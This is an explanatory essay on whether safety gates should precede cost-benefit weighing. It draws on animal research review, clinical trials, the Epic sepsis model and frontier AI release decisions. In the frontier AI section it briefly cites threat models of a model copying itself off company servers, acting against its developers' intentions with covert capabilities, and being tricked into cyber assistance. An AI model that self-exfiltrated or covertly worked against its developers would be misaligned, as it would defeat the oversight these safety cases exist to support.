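# Safety gates and cost-benefit weighing in AI deployment decisions: which should come first

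## What a safety gate is and what it means to check it first

A safety gate is a condition that a project must meet to go ahead, whatever its expected benefits. A weighing compares a project's expected harms with its expected benefits, so a large enough benefit can make up for a harm. Ethics committees, engineers, regulators and AI companies use both when deciding whether to approve something risky, but they combine them in different ways. Some procedures require a sound design, competent staff or a limit on risk before anyone looks at benefits. Others weigh everything together, so a weak design or a high risk is one drawback among several. People disagree about which should come first partly because their values differ and partly because they confuse at least three senses of "first". An argument for one sense often doesn't support the others.

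### Gates and weighings

A safety gate is a condition that a project must meet to be approved, however large its expected benefit. In a weighing, a large enough gain in one place can make up for a shortfall in another. To tell which kind a condition is, we can imagine a project that falls short of it and keep raising the expected benefit while leaving the shortfall unchanged. The condition is a gate if the verdict stays at no, and an item in a weighing if the verdict eventually changes to yes.

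Consumer researchers have standard names for this distinction. Marketing Dictionary's *Choice Criteria* calls a rule compensatory if the chooser rates each criterion separately and combines the ratings arithmetically, so that good ratings offset bad ones. Under a conjunctive rule, which is noncompensatory, the chooser sets a minimum acceptable level for every criterion. A project passes a weighing when B − H > 0, where B is the expected benefit and H is the expected harm in the same unit. It passes a set of gates when s₁ ≥ m₁, s₂ ≥ m₂ and so on, where each s is the project's score on one condition and each m is the minimum for that condition. B does not appear in these inequalities, so increasing B cannot make a project pass a gate it has failed.

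*A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) builds the idea into a statistical model of consumers, in which a product that fails the screen has zero probability of purchase. The model also allows the screen to be compensatory, meaning that a product's strengths can offset its weaknesses. A shortlist made this way comes from a rough weighing, so the early stage is not a gate even though it removes options. Giving harm a very heavy weight does not create a gate either. A regulator who counts every unit of harm a thousand times will reject nearly everything, but will still approve a project with a large enough benefit.

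The word "gate" is also a poor guide, because project managers use it for any scheduled decision point. The 2026 paper *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a "gate review" at an example company called RobotCorp. The head of product development must decide whether to keep paying for safety controls, and the decision depends on whether the company can control the risk so that benefits sufficiently outweigh costs. By the definition above, this review is a scheduled cost-benefit weighing rather than a safety gate.

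Animal research uses both a weighing and a gate. *Uncontrolled pain*, an article that calls for better study design, lists three ethical requirements. Scientists should minimize harm by using fewer animals, alternatives to live animals and gentler procedures. Committees should ensure a proper balance between the harm to the animals and the expected benefit. And an absolute cap on suffering should rule out experiments that involve severe suffering. A more promising experiment can justify more discomfort under the balance requirement, but no expected benefit can justify exceeding the cap.

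A defender of gates cannot claim to avoid weighing altogether, because a gate's level is often set by weighing harms against benefits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries define acceptable risk. It concludes that whoever sets such a level must decide how to weigh potential harms and benefits, how much the cost of reducing risk should count, and how to handle uncertainty about these factors. The limit can still work as a gate once it is set. An official may consider the value of air travel when setting a limit for aircraft in general, then refuse to accept a particular aircraft's usefulness as grounds for an exception.

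### Three senses of "first"

A check can come first in time without being the most important. *When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes five gates for a company deciding whether to hand a human role to AI. The first requires automation to bring a net economic benefit of at least 15%. It comes first because it takes little effort to apply, and a role that fails it needs no risk assessment. The other four gates cover matters such as irreversible damage, regulatory exposure and customer trust, and no economic benefit, however large, makes up for failing one of them.

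A check comes first in priority when nothing can outweigh failing it. The cap on severe suffering has this priority even though it is last in its list, and a committee could apply it at the end of a review without weakening it. The strictest version of this idea is lexical priority, in which decision-makers must fully satisfy one consideration before a lower-ranked one counts at all. A gate is less strict because it requires only a minimum.

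A check comes first as a precondition when the cost-benefit weighing has no meaningful input until the project passes it. *The 12 Rs Framework as a Comprehensive, Unifying Construct*, a set of principles for animal research, makes harm-benefit analysis the final step, and the benefit side depends partly on how likely the study is to succeed. The expected benefit can be written as p × V, where p is the chance that the study delivers its result and V is the value of that result. The animals bear the harm whatever p is, but if the design cannot produce the result, p is zero and so is the expected benefit, however large V is. If nobody has examined the design, any value for p is a guess.

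Each sense of "first" needs a different defence. Running a check early is a matter of convenience and cost. Giving it priority requires an argument that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit, which many people reject. Treating it as a precondition doesn't require that argument, because even someone who thinks a large enough benefit can justify any risk still needs an actual value for p. A check can also be first in one sense but not in another. For example, a hospital buying software might require that patient records never leave its own servers. That rule has priority, but the hospital can estimate the software's benefit without it and can apply the rule at any stage.

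### Three triage tools

Suppose the hospital wants software for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, and compares three tools. Benefit and harm are in the same unit. "Validated" means a study has shown that the tool sorts real patients correctly.

| Tool | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit | Validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 80 | Yes |
| B | 160 | 30 | 130 | No |
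| C | 60 | 5 | 55 | Yes |

A hospital that only weighs costs and benefits installs B, for a net benefit of 130. A hospital that checks validation first rules out B because nobody has validated it, then compares A with C and installs A, for a net benefit of 80. A hospital that picks the best tool first and checks validation afterwards chooses B, rejects it and installs nothing, even though it could have used A.

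The hospital can fix this by considering the next-best tool after it rejects B. It then finds that A passes and installs it. If the hospital keeps going down its list this way, choosing first and checking first always lead to the same tool (ties aside), namely the best one that passes. The problem arose because the hospital discarded every tool except its first choice. Real procedures may well do the same. For example, a committee that receives only one application, for the project its sponsors already liked best, has no next-best option to consider if it rejects that project.

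On these figures, the hospital gives up 50 units of net benefit by following the gate, the difference between 130 and 80. But the 160 in the table belongs to a tool that no study has shown to work, so validation here is a precondition as well as a gate. A careful weigher would discount the 160. Suppose B has probability p of delivering its full benefit, otherwise delivers none, and does 30 units of harm either way. Its expected net benefit is 160p − 30, which beats A's 80 only if p is above 0.6875. Someone who puts p at 0.5 gets 50 for B and installs A, as the gate requires.

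A weighing that accounts for the missing evidence can therefore reach the same decision as the gate, but the decisions differ once the promised benefit is large enough. With p still at 0.5, B wins the weighing as soon as its benefit, if it works, exceeds 220. The validation gate excludes B however large the promised benefit is, until somebody runs the study. Supporters of gates consider this the purpose of a gate, because they distrust large promises with no evidence behind them. Supporters of weighing think the hospital is turning down a good bet.

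Shoppers also commonly screen first and weigh second. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) describe mixed rules, in which consumers use minimum requirements to eliminate most products and then trade off the features of the rest. *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model* separates the same two stages. Ding and colleagues point out that such rules can be rational because they save the effort of comparing everything. Saving effort is a good reason to screen early, but it does little to justify giving the screen priority over the weighing. A shopper who screens out expensive cars to save time would presumably look again if someone pointed out an extraordinary one.

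The information used at the gate still matters when comparing the options that pass. A and C are both validated, but if the study of A was small and the study of C was large, the comparison between them should take that difference into account. It is easy to forget this and treat all the options that pass a gate as equally good on what it tested.

### One system and one verdict

The order of the tests can do damage when the hospital is choosing among tools. Now suppose it has a single tool to approve or reject. The tool must be validated, keep patient records on the hospital's servers, and be expected to do more good than harm. Staff can run these three tests in six different orders, but if the results are fixed, every order gives the same verdict, because the hospital approves the tool only if it passes all three. This is true even though the third test weighs benefits against harms, because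 its result counts only as pass or fail.

The order does affect how much an assessment costs, since staff can stop at the first failure. It also affects the record, because a test that nobody ran leaves no evidence for the next applicant or a later inquiry. And it may influence the assessors, who might judge a borderline validation study more leniently if they have just read that the tool will save many lives. In that case the results depend on the order, and the proof, which assumes they are fixed, no longer applies.

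The order of the tests also affects the result when the project can change between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, objects to asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks because the question treats AI as a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build the system, so how to build it matters as well as whether to build it. If a project fails a safety check, the builders can revise it before its costs and benefits are weighed, and the estimate of harm will then differ from the one used if the weighing had come first.

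The six orders can also give different results when the consequence of failing depends on which gate a role fails. In *When Not to Automate*, a role that fails the regulatory gate becomes a hybrid, in which AI does the work under human supervision. If a role fails the customer-trust gate, a human makes the decisions with AI assistance. Some roles would fail both gates. These become hybrids because the regulatory gate comes earlier, but if the two gates were swapped, a human would keep the decision.

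Outside such cases, a person who insists on "safety first" in a yes-or-no decision must be claiming either that safety should be a gate rather than one item in the weighing, or that the order of the steps biases the result.

### Frontier models and who releases them

In AI, the decisions at issue mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and some base it on the amount of computing that went into a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, covers frontier models as California law defines them and "general-purpose models with systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. What counts as a frontier model was still one of the unanswered questions about a planned US federal review in July 2026, according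 to Hess (2026) in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

Deployment means putting a system into use, whether inside or outside the company that built it. A model can do damage before any customer sees it, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

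The developer normally decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Eadicicco (2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

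Governments have so far done more to check AI companies' claims than to decide which models may be released. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that California's law lets companies design their own risk management and empowers public bodies to verify their claims, and that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Federal arrangements are voluntary. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported one such agreement in June, and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an October document from the White House and leading companies as a path toward self-regulation. A gate cannot stop a release unless someone has the authority to refuse it, and *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026) argues that every such arrangement should name the person inside the organisation who can refuse,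 the person who answers for saying yes, and the outsiders who check the decision.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers required safeguards, which are measures that reduce risk, such as monitoring, access limits or protection against theft. When a model crosses a threshold, a gate applies, and the model fails it only if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company judged its model Astra to have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared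 with 59% for its predecessor. Two days later, the company released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions another gate, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff may use it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) explains how to begin one. The developer describes the whole system, including the people and procedures around the model, and states the exact decision, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat window. It then breaks the broad claim that nothing catastrophic will happen into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model copying itself off the company's servers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. Its argument about models that might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims,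 including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Developers, however, seldom face a simple yes-or-no decision. They can offer a model to everyone, to vetted customers or only to their own staff, which makes the decision more like the choice among triage tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimated the expected harm from cyberattacks under several such release conditions. For the most advanced models of June 2026, the estimate for public access exceeded the range of harm that the paper proposes as acceptable, and only internal use fell clearly below it. Access for trusted customers might qualify if independent audits confirmed the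 safeguards. The paper treats its numbers as illustrative, but having several release options makes the order of checking and weighing matter. A developer that picks public release as the most beneficial option, checks it and stops when it fails ends up releasing nothing, like the hospital that rejected B and considered no other tool. Under OpenAI's procedure, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend different deployment conditions or stronger safeguards when it finds the existing safeguards insufficient.

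## Sound design and competence as conditions for having a benefit to weigh

The case for checking design and competence before benefits rests on a short argument:

1. A benefit can justify a harm only if the harm helps to bring the benefit about.
2. A project with a bad design or incompetent staff will not reliably bring its benefit about.
3. Reviewers who do not know how likely a project is to succeed cannot say how much benefit to set against the harm.
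4. So reviewers should check design and competence before they weigh.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, including people who would settle every question by weighing costs and benefits. A laboratory cannot justify hurting rats in a useless experiment by pointing out that cancer research as a whole saves lives, because those lives do not depend on that experiment. The second premise is a matter of degree, since an experiment with no untreated animals for comparison may still happen to find a real effect. The third premise is about information, so it supports a conclusion about what reviewers should find out first, but not about how good a design has to be. The argument clearly rules out a project that has no chance of working, but it is much less clear whether it rules out one with a 30% chance.

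Competence affects both the expected benefit and the expected harm. An untrained surgeon is less likely to get a usable result from an animal and more likely to cause it pain.

The argument is easiest to examine in animal research, where European law requires reviewers to weigh harm against benefit and ethicists have argued for years about what should come before the weighing. Committees that review trials on people also ask about scientific validity.

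### How European law reviews an animal experiment

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. A project may begin only after a national authority has evaluated it favourably. Under Article 38, the authority must verify that the project is scientifically or educationally justified or required by law, that its purposes justify using animals, and that its design makes the procedures as humane as possible. The article lists six parts of the evaluation. The authority assesses the objectives and predicted benefits, checks that the project avoids unnecessary harm, classifies the severity of the procedures, carries out a harm-benefit analysis, examines any requested exceptions and decides whether to review the project afterwards. The harm-benefit analysis is fourth on the list, but the article does not require the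 authority to finish one part before starting the next.

Competence is more firmly established as a gate, because the rules on it apply regardless of an experiment's expected benefit. Laboratories need an authorisation separate from the approval of any project. People who design experiments must be trained in a relevant science and know the species. People who carry out procedures work under supervision until they have shown they can do them properly.

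The rules on scientific quality are looser. According to the preamble, it is essential to evaluate the validity of the expected result, but under Article 38 a project can also meet the criterion simply because the law requires it. A safety test that a regulator demands therefore qualifies on this criterion even if scientists doubt that it predicts anything.

If a project used non-human primates or involved severe procedures, the authority must assess after it ends whether it achieved its objectives. Over time, reviewers could learn from these assessments how often projects of a given kind succeed, which they need to know under the third premise.

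The check for unnecessary harm follows the "3Rs", which W. M. S. Russell and R. L. Burch introduced in 1959. *Perceptions of 3R implementation in European animal research* quotes their definitions. Replacement means using "non-sentient material" instead of animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to obtain information "of a given amount and precision". Refinement means making the remaining procedures less frequent or less severe. European law turns part of this check into a gate by barring scientists from using live animals if EU legislation recognises another way to get the result.

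Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same information, so a study does not meet this definition merely by using few animals. If researchers use too few to detect the effect they are looking for, they harm every animal in the study without any benefit.

The 3Rs also take the aim of the research as given. Russell and Burch did not conceive them as ethical principles, according to *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles*, although people now use them mainly to justify animal experiments morally. A researcher can follow all three and still be pursuing a question whose answer would not justify the harm to the animals.

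### Suitable protocols and necessary harm

Eggel and Würbel (2020), in *Internal consistency and compatibility of the 3Rs and 3Vs principles*, give the most developed version of the precondition argument. They hold that a harm-benefit analysis requires that the study protocol is scientifically suitable and that using and harming animals is necessary for the study's aims. The 3Rs guide the judgement about necessity. Eggel and Würbel judge suitability by the "3Vs", three kinds of scientific validity.

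In a test of a stroke drug in mice, construct validity concerns whether the experiment represents what it is supposed to, such as whether the injury in the mice resembles a human stroke. Norecopa, a Norwegian platform for the 3Rs, explains that internal validity covers the scientific rationale, such as suitable control groups, and the measures against bias. If the scientists know which mice received the drug, they may see recovery where there is none. External validity concerns design features that help people judge whether the result would hold elsewhere, for example in older mice or in another laboratory.

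These requirements can conflict. The Directive requires scientists to choose procedures that use the fewest animals, cause the least pain and are most likely to give satisfactory results, but the procedure that uses the fewest animals may not cause the least pain. In a Swedish study, some committee members accepted using more animals if each suffered less, while about a third rejected that trade-off. Eggel and Würbel find only a few such conflicts, and they think that scientists can resolve them through better design or that committees can deal with them in the harm-benefit analysis. The second remedy makes the sequence less clean, because the committee then settles part of a precondition during the weighing.

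Committees seldom examine scientific validity in practice. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve empirical studies published between late 2012 and mid-2024. Only one examined how committees assess the quality of research designs. It found that such assessments are rare in the United States, where committees lack clear guidance on whether they must make them. Some members of American committees said they examined the research less closely when they trusted the applicant's expertise. Trust in the applicant's competence then replaces some scrutiny of the design, although a well-known scientist can still submit a weak protocol.

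Milford and colleagues recommend requiring committees to assess validity before they weigh harm against benefit. They cite evidence that internal validity in protocols correlates with internal validity in the resulting publications. If so, reviewers can spot many weak studies while there is still time to improve them. However, the evidence is small in quantity and comes mostly from the United States and Sweden.

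### Whether weighing adds anything

If a project has an acceptable purpose and a sound design and causes no avoidable harm, there may seem to be little left to weigh. Grimm, Olsson and Sandøe (2019), in *Harm–benefit analysis*, asked what the weighing adds. Regulators had mainly required an acceptable purpose and compliance with the 3Rs, but increasingly added the weighing as a third condition.

In principle, weighing harm against benefit gives a committee grounds to reject a study that meets both the 3Rs and the 3Vs. The 3Rs reduce harm to the minimum that the aim requires, but that minimum may be terrible. A flawless study of a minor question could still involve severe suffering. The committee can object only by comparing the suffering with the importance of the question, or by applying a fixed cap on suffering.

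The evidence about practice is less encouraging. Most of the 20 Swedish committee members interviewed in one study agreed that the committees discussed the "wrong" questions and did not weigh harm against benefit. One suggested reason is that members can agree on technical matters but probably not on whether an experiment is worth the suffering. Of 28 Canadian members in another study, half did some kind of harm-benefit analysis, and only a quarter generally required the benefit to exceed the harm. Several said they could not do the analysis because benefits were too hard to assess. Many wanted an upper limit on harm whatever the benefit.

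Committees are also inconsistent. When other committees reviewed recent decisions by 50 American committees, there was no significant relation between the first and second recommendations. This doesn't show that weighing in particular caused the inconsistency, since the recommendations covered everything the committees look at. But the two reviews agreed closely on how much pain the animals would feel, the one item for which the committees had a detailed scale with examples.

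Scales of this kind exist for the whole decision. In 1992 the physicist David Porter proposed scoring experiments on eight items, including the aim, the pain, the number of animals and the "realistic potential of experiment to achieve objective". A low total meant a less problematic project. Because soundness is only one of the eight items, good animal care can make up for a poor chance of success. Grimm and colleagues knew of no review system that used such a scoring model. An Austrian project tried to develop one with industry, scientists, authorities and animal protection groups, but the participants could not agree on the criteria, the weights, the measurements or how to combine them.

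Grimm and colleagues conclude that weighing can add a lot of value, including more open and consistent decisions, if committees deliberate using explicit criteria. But their own evidence suggests that many committees were getting little of this value.

In *Harm-Benefit Analysis May Not Be the Best Approach*, Gutfreund (2020), a neuroscientist who headed an animal research committee for years, proposes replacing the weighing of harms against benefits with two separate conditions. The research must have some benefit for society, and the harm must be minimal and scientifically justified. Committees would still examine the feasibility and quality of the research, but they would not rank its aims by importance.

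Gutfreund argues that weighing harm against benefit can increase suffering. For example, a drug trial might be able to use animals with either the full disease or a milder form. The milder form is adequate for testing the drug, so refinement favours it. But a trial on severely ill animals might show a more impressive recovery, and a committee that counts benefits may allow the worse suffering for that reason. Strictly, the committee should have settled on the milder form before it weighed anything, but Gutfreund replies that the minimum necessary harm is vague in practice, so a large promised benefit can influence where a committee sets it.

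His proposal has a gap, though. Almost any competent study at an accredited institute yields some knowledge, so it passes his first condition, and severe harm passes the second if the question requires it. He tries to narrow the gap by asking for a solid theoretical background. For example, suppose a scientist wants to play loud classical music to mice for 12 hours a day and then kill them to examine their brains. The scientist would first have to explain why this music should change the brain. This requirement excludes poorly grounded questions but still allows well-grounded questions of little importance.

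### A tool that examines the outcome first

*Solving the riddle by puzzling it out* (Hajosi and Grimm, 2025) presents a tool for harm-benefit analysis that combines structured criteria with committee discussion. A project must comply with the 3Rs before the analysis begins. The first step of the analysis is to establish that the project can deliver relevant knowledge, because Hajosi and Grimm consider the analysis "futile" without a meaningful outcome. The committee considers harm and benefit only after that.

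The tool distinguishes a study's outcome from its benefit. The outcome is what people will know at the end, such as whether a substance works against a disease. The benefit is what they hope to do with that knowledge, such as curing patients. Experts or a funding agency's reviewers examine the methods, and the committee grades the outcome as low, intermediate or high according to its impact, relevance and likelihood. Sound methods are therefore required before grading and also affect the grade.

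Harm has four categories, and the worst-affected animal determines which one applies. In an example with 325 rodents, 50 develop lethal tumours, 25 never wake from anaesthesia, 100 suffer moderately and 150 are expected to show no ill effects. The project counts as severe because of the 50 with tumours. The total number of animals is secondary. Hajosi and Grimm reason that the number is either right or wrong for the study, and that a wrong number is a reason to fail it.

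The committee then compares harm with outcome in a grid of twelve cells, and the expected benefit can shift the result only within limits. Hajosi and Grimm defend this by arguing that the animals' suffering is a necessary means to the knowledge, while a cure depends on many later events that the experiment does not control. This approach closely fits the first premise of the precondition argument, and it requires a judgement that committees have a better chance of making. But two equally sound studies could get similar verdicts even if one might lead to a treatment for thousands of patients and the other would interest a few specialists, a difference that many people care about. No committee had validated the grid when the tool appeared, so nobody knows yet whether it makes decisions more consistent.

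### AI systems that may not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji et al., 2022) objects that debates about AI often take for granted that the systems work. It finds that earlier work acknowledged the problem of AI systems that do not function but did little to discuss it systematically. It also gathers evidence that AI research has problems with validity and evaluation, that AI products are hard to engineer correctly, and that the label "AI" invites inflated claims. Under the precondition argument, a buyer who weighs the advertised benefit of such a product against its risks has skipped the second premise.

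A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows how this can happen. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can act early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis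 than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at its usual alert settings, caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, so among 1,000 stays the model would catch about 23 of 70 cases, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

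According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic responded that a higher alert threshold, which reduces false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But a higher threshold cannot catch more cases, and it doesn't change the area under the curve, because that measure covers every possible threshold.

Epic had tested its model before hospitals bought it, so a hospital that merely asked whether a validation study existed would have let it through. The trouble lay in what the study had tested. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give three possible reasons for the original model's poor results, and these match the three kinds of validity in animal research rather well:

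- Developers had compared its predictions with labels that were not clinical. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. This is a problem of construct validity.
- The model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by repeating what they knew. This is closest to a problem of internal validity.
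- The model did not carry over well from one hospital to another, which is a problem of external validity.

Later studies confirm that the results depend heavily on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an area under the curve of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Individual validations have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The advertised accuracy was therefore least reliable in the hospitals with the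 most sepsis, which presumably have the most to gain from a warning system.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the old one in all four. When they set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that many ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

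The new version can evidently predict sepsis, but that does not show that it helps patients. The distinction is similar to the one between outcome and benefit in the Vienna and Columbia tool. At the four sites, the typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis. That makes a benefit plausible, but the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

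By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 still used the original, according to Epic. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients, and they advise hospitals to do so. Local testing can also show that a tool works well. The original model reached 0.84 at one of the four sites, so a ban based on the 2021 study would have removed it from a hospital where it predicted fairly well.

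### Multiplying the benefit by its probability

Someone who prefers a single weighing can accept nearly everything above and still reject the gate. Reviewers can multiply the benefit by the probability of success, as with the unvalidated triage tool, and approve deployments that are worth the risk but would fail the gate.

Laber, Newcomer and colleagues (2016) propose a procedure along these lines for animal research in *Recommendations for Addressing Harm–Benefit Analysis and Implementation in Ethical Evaluation*. They treat the quality of the design and the likelihood of success as factors that affect the benefit. Staff competence affects both the likelihood of success and the harm. Reviewers mark each factor with a colour, deliberately avoiding numbers, and then judge the factors together. In one example, however, Laber and colleagues come close to making competence a gate, because they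 say authorities should make sure that essential resources and expertise are in place before a study goes ahead.

The objection succeeds in a case like the following. Suppose a committee receives 100 applications. Half have sound designs with a 90% chance of producing a correct result, and half have flawed designs with a 10% chance. Every study does 40 units of harm, and a correct result is worth 100. If nobody examines the designs, the average chance of a correct result is 50%, so each application has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10. The committee approves all of them, for a total of 1,000. If it examines the designs first, the expected net benefit is 50 for each sound study and −30 for each flawed one. It approves only the sound ones, for a total of 2,500. A committee that relies only on weighing therefore has reason to examine designs first, as long as the examination uses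 up less than 15 units of value per application.

Now suppose a correct result is worth 500. A flawed study has an expected net benefit of 0.1 × 500 − 40 = 10, so the committee should approve it too, and examining the designs no longer changes any decision. A gate would still reject the 50 flawed studies, losing an expected net benefit of 10 on each.

| Value of a correct result | Extra harm if the study fails | Net benefit, sound design | Net benefit, flawed design |
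|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | −30 |
| 500 | 0 | 410 | 10 |
| 500 | 30 | 407 | −17 |

One reply, shown in the last row, is that a failed study may do more than waste animals. A false result can send other scientists in the wrong direction, just as a poor sepsis model can distract staff from patients who need them. If p is the probability of a correct result, V its value, M the extra harm from failure and H the harm of doing the study, the expected net benefit is pV − (1 − p)M − H. With M at 30, the flawed study is no longer worth doing. A careful cost-benefit analysis can include M, but simply multiplying the benefit by its probability leaves it out.

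Another reply is that applicants can usually repair a flawed design. Suppose that adding a control group and assigning animals at random costs 20 units and raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%. If a correct result is worth 500 and failure causes no extra harm, the repaired study is worth 390 instead of 10. Even someone who only weighs costs and benefits would then reject the flawed version, because it would waste most of the animals' suffering when a better study was available. The suitability of the protocol becomes a question of whether the harm is necessary. The reply fails when nobody can repair the design at a reasonable cost, for example because a disease is so rare that a large enough study is impossible.

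The remaining replies concern the numbers themselves. Eggel and Grimm (2018) argue in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient* that research is too uncertain for the societal benefit of a proposal to be assessed in advance. If they are right, V is unknown, and multiplying it by a probability does not help. But this argument is awkward for defenders of the usual sequence, because it undermines the weighing that follows the gate as much as the weighing that would replace it. It fits better with Gutfreund's proposal, or with a tool that compares harm mainly with knowledge.

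The probability is easier to estimate, but reviewers still have to estimate it. In 1986 the biologist Patrick Bateson proposed a way of weighing animal experiments that included "likelihood of benefit" as one of three dimensions. Grimm and colleagues found that it seemed to play little or no role in committees. If reviewers don't discount the benefit by its probability, the discount can't replace a gate. The same difficulty arises with the sepsis model, where the number is more precise. A hospital that discounted the benefit using Epic's own accuracy figures would have discounted it too little. It could have found the right figure only by testing the model on its own patients, which is the check that the objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

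A committee still needs to examine a design before weighing costs and benefits, but the objection shows that the precondition argument alone cannot justify rejecting every project below a fixed standard, such as an 80% chance of success. A committee that wants such a standard needs another reason, for instance that it cannot reliably tell a 10% chance from a 30% chance, or that applicants exaggerate the value of their work.

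Hospitals can easily test many AI tools before putting patients at risk. Wong and colleagues ran the old sepsis model silently, so it scored patients without alerting anyone. A hospital considering a new model can do the same and learn how well it predicts before any alert affects care. Animal researchers have no equivalent, because they can only learn whether a design works by running the experiment that harms the animals. A silent trial doesn't show how staff respond to alerts, and it suits tools with one defined task. A general-purpose model has no single promised result to test, so its developer would have to check each important use separately.

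## The order of checks in research on people and on dangerous pathogens

People, unlike animals, can refuse to take part in research that might harm them. Committees that review clinical trials therefore check consent and the choice of participants as well as the design and the balance of risks and benefits. In research on dangerous pathogens, a laboratory accident can also harm people who never took part. The conditions in both fields' rules are numbered, and readers can easily mistake the numbers for a ranking or a required sequence.

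### Seven requirements for a clinical trial

Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, drew on earlier codes to set out seven requirements:

1. Value: the study could improve health or produce important knowledge.
2. Scientific validity: its methods can answer the question, with enough participants and a workable plan.
3. Fair subject selection: researchers choose participants for scientific reasons, and not because some people are easy to exploit or well connected.
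4. Favourable risk-benefit ratio: researchers minimise the risks, enhance the benefits to participants, and show that the benefits to participants and society are proportionate to the risks or outweigh them.
5. Independent review: people with no stake in the study can approve, change or stop it.
6. Informed consent: participants understand the study and join voluntarily.
7. Respect for enrolled subjects: they can withdraw, and researchers protect their privacy and monitor their welfare.

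Emanuel and colleagues say the list is chronological, running from the idea for a study to its conduct. They do not claim that earlier items matter more, and a study must satisfy all seven. A review committee does not work in quite the same order. Independent review is fifth, but the reviewers examine the plans for consent, a later item, before anyone has been asked to take part.

Some of the order exists because later checks depend on earlier ones. Emanuel and colleagues hold that an invalid study cannot produce any benefit and so cannot justify any risk, the same precondition argument made in animal research. When they weigh risks against benefits, they assume the study will benefit society if it has already passed the checks on value and validity. A committee that did the weighing first would have no grounds for that assumption.

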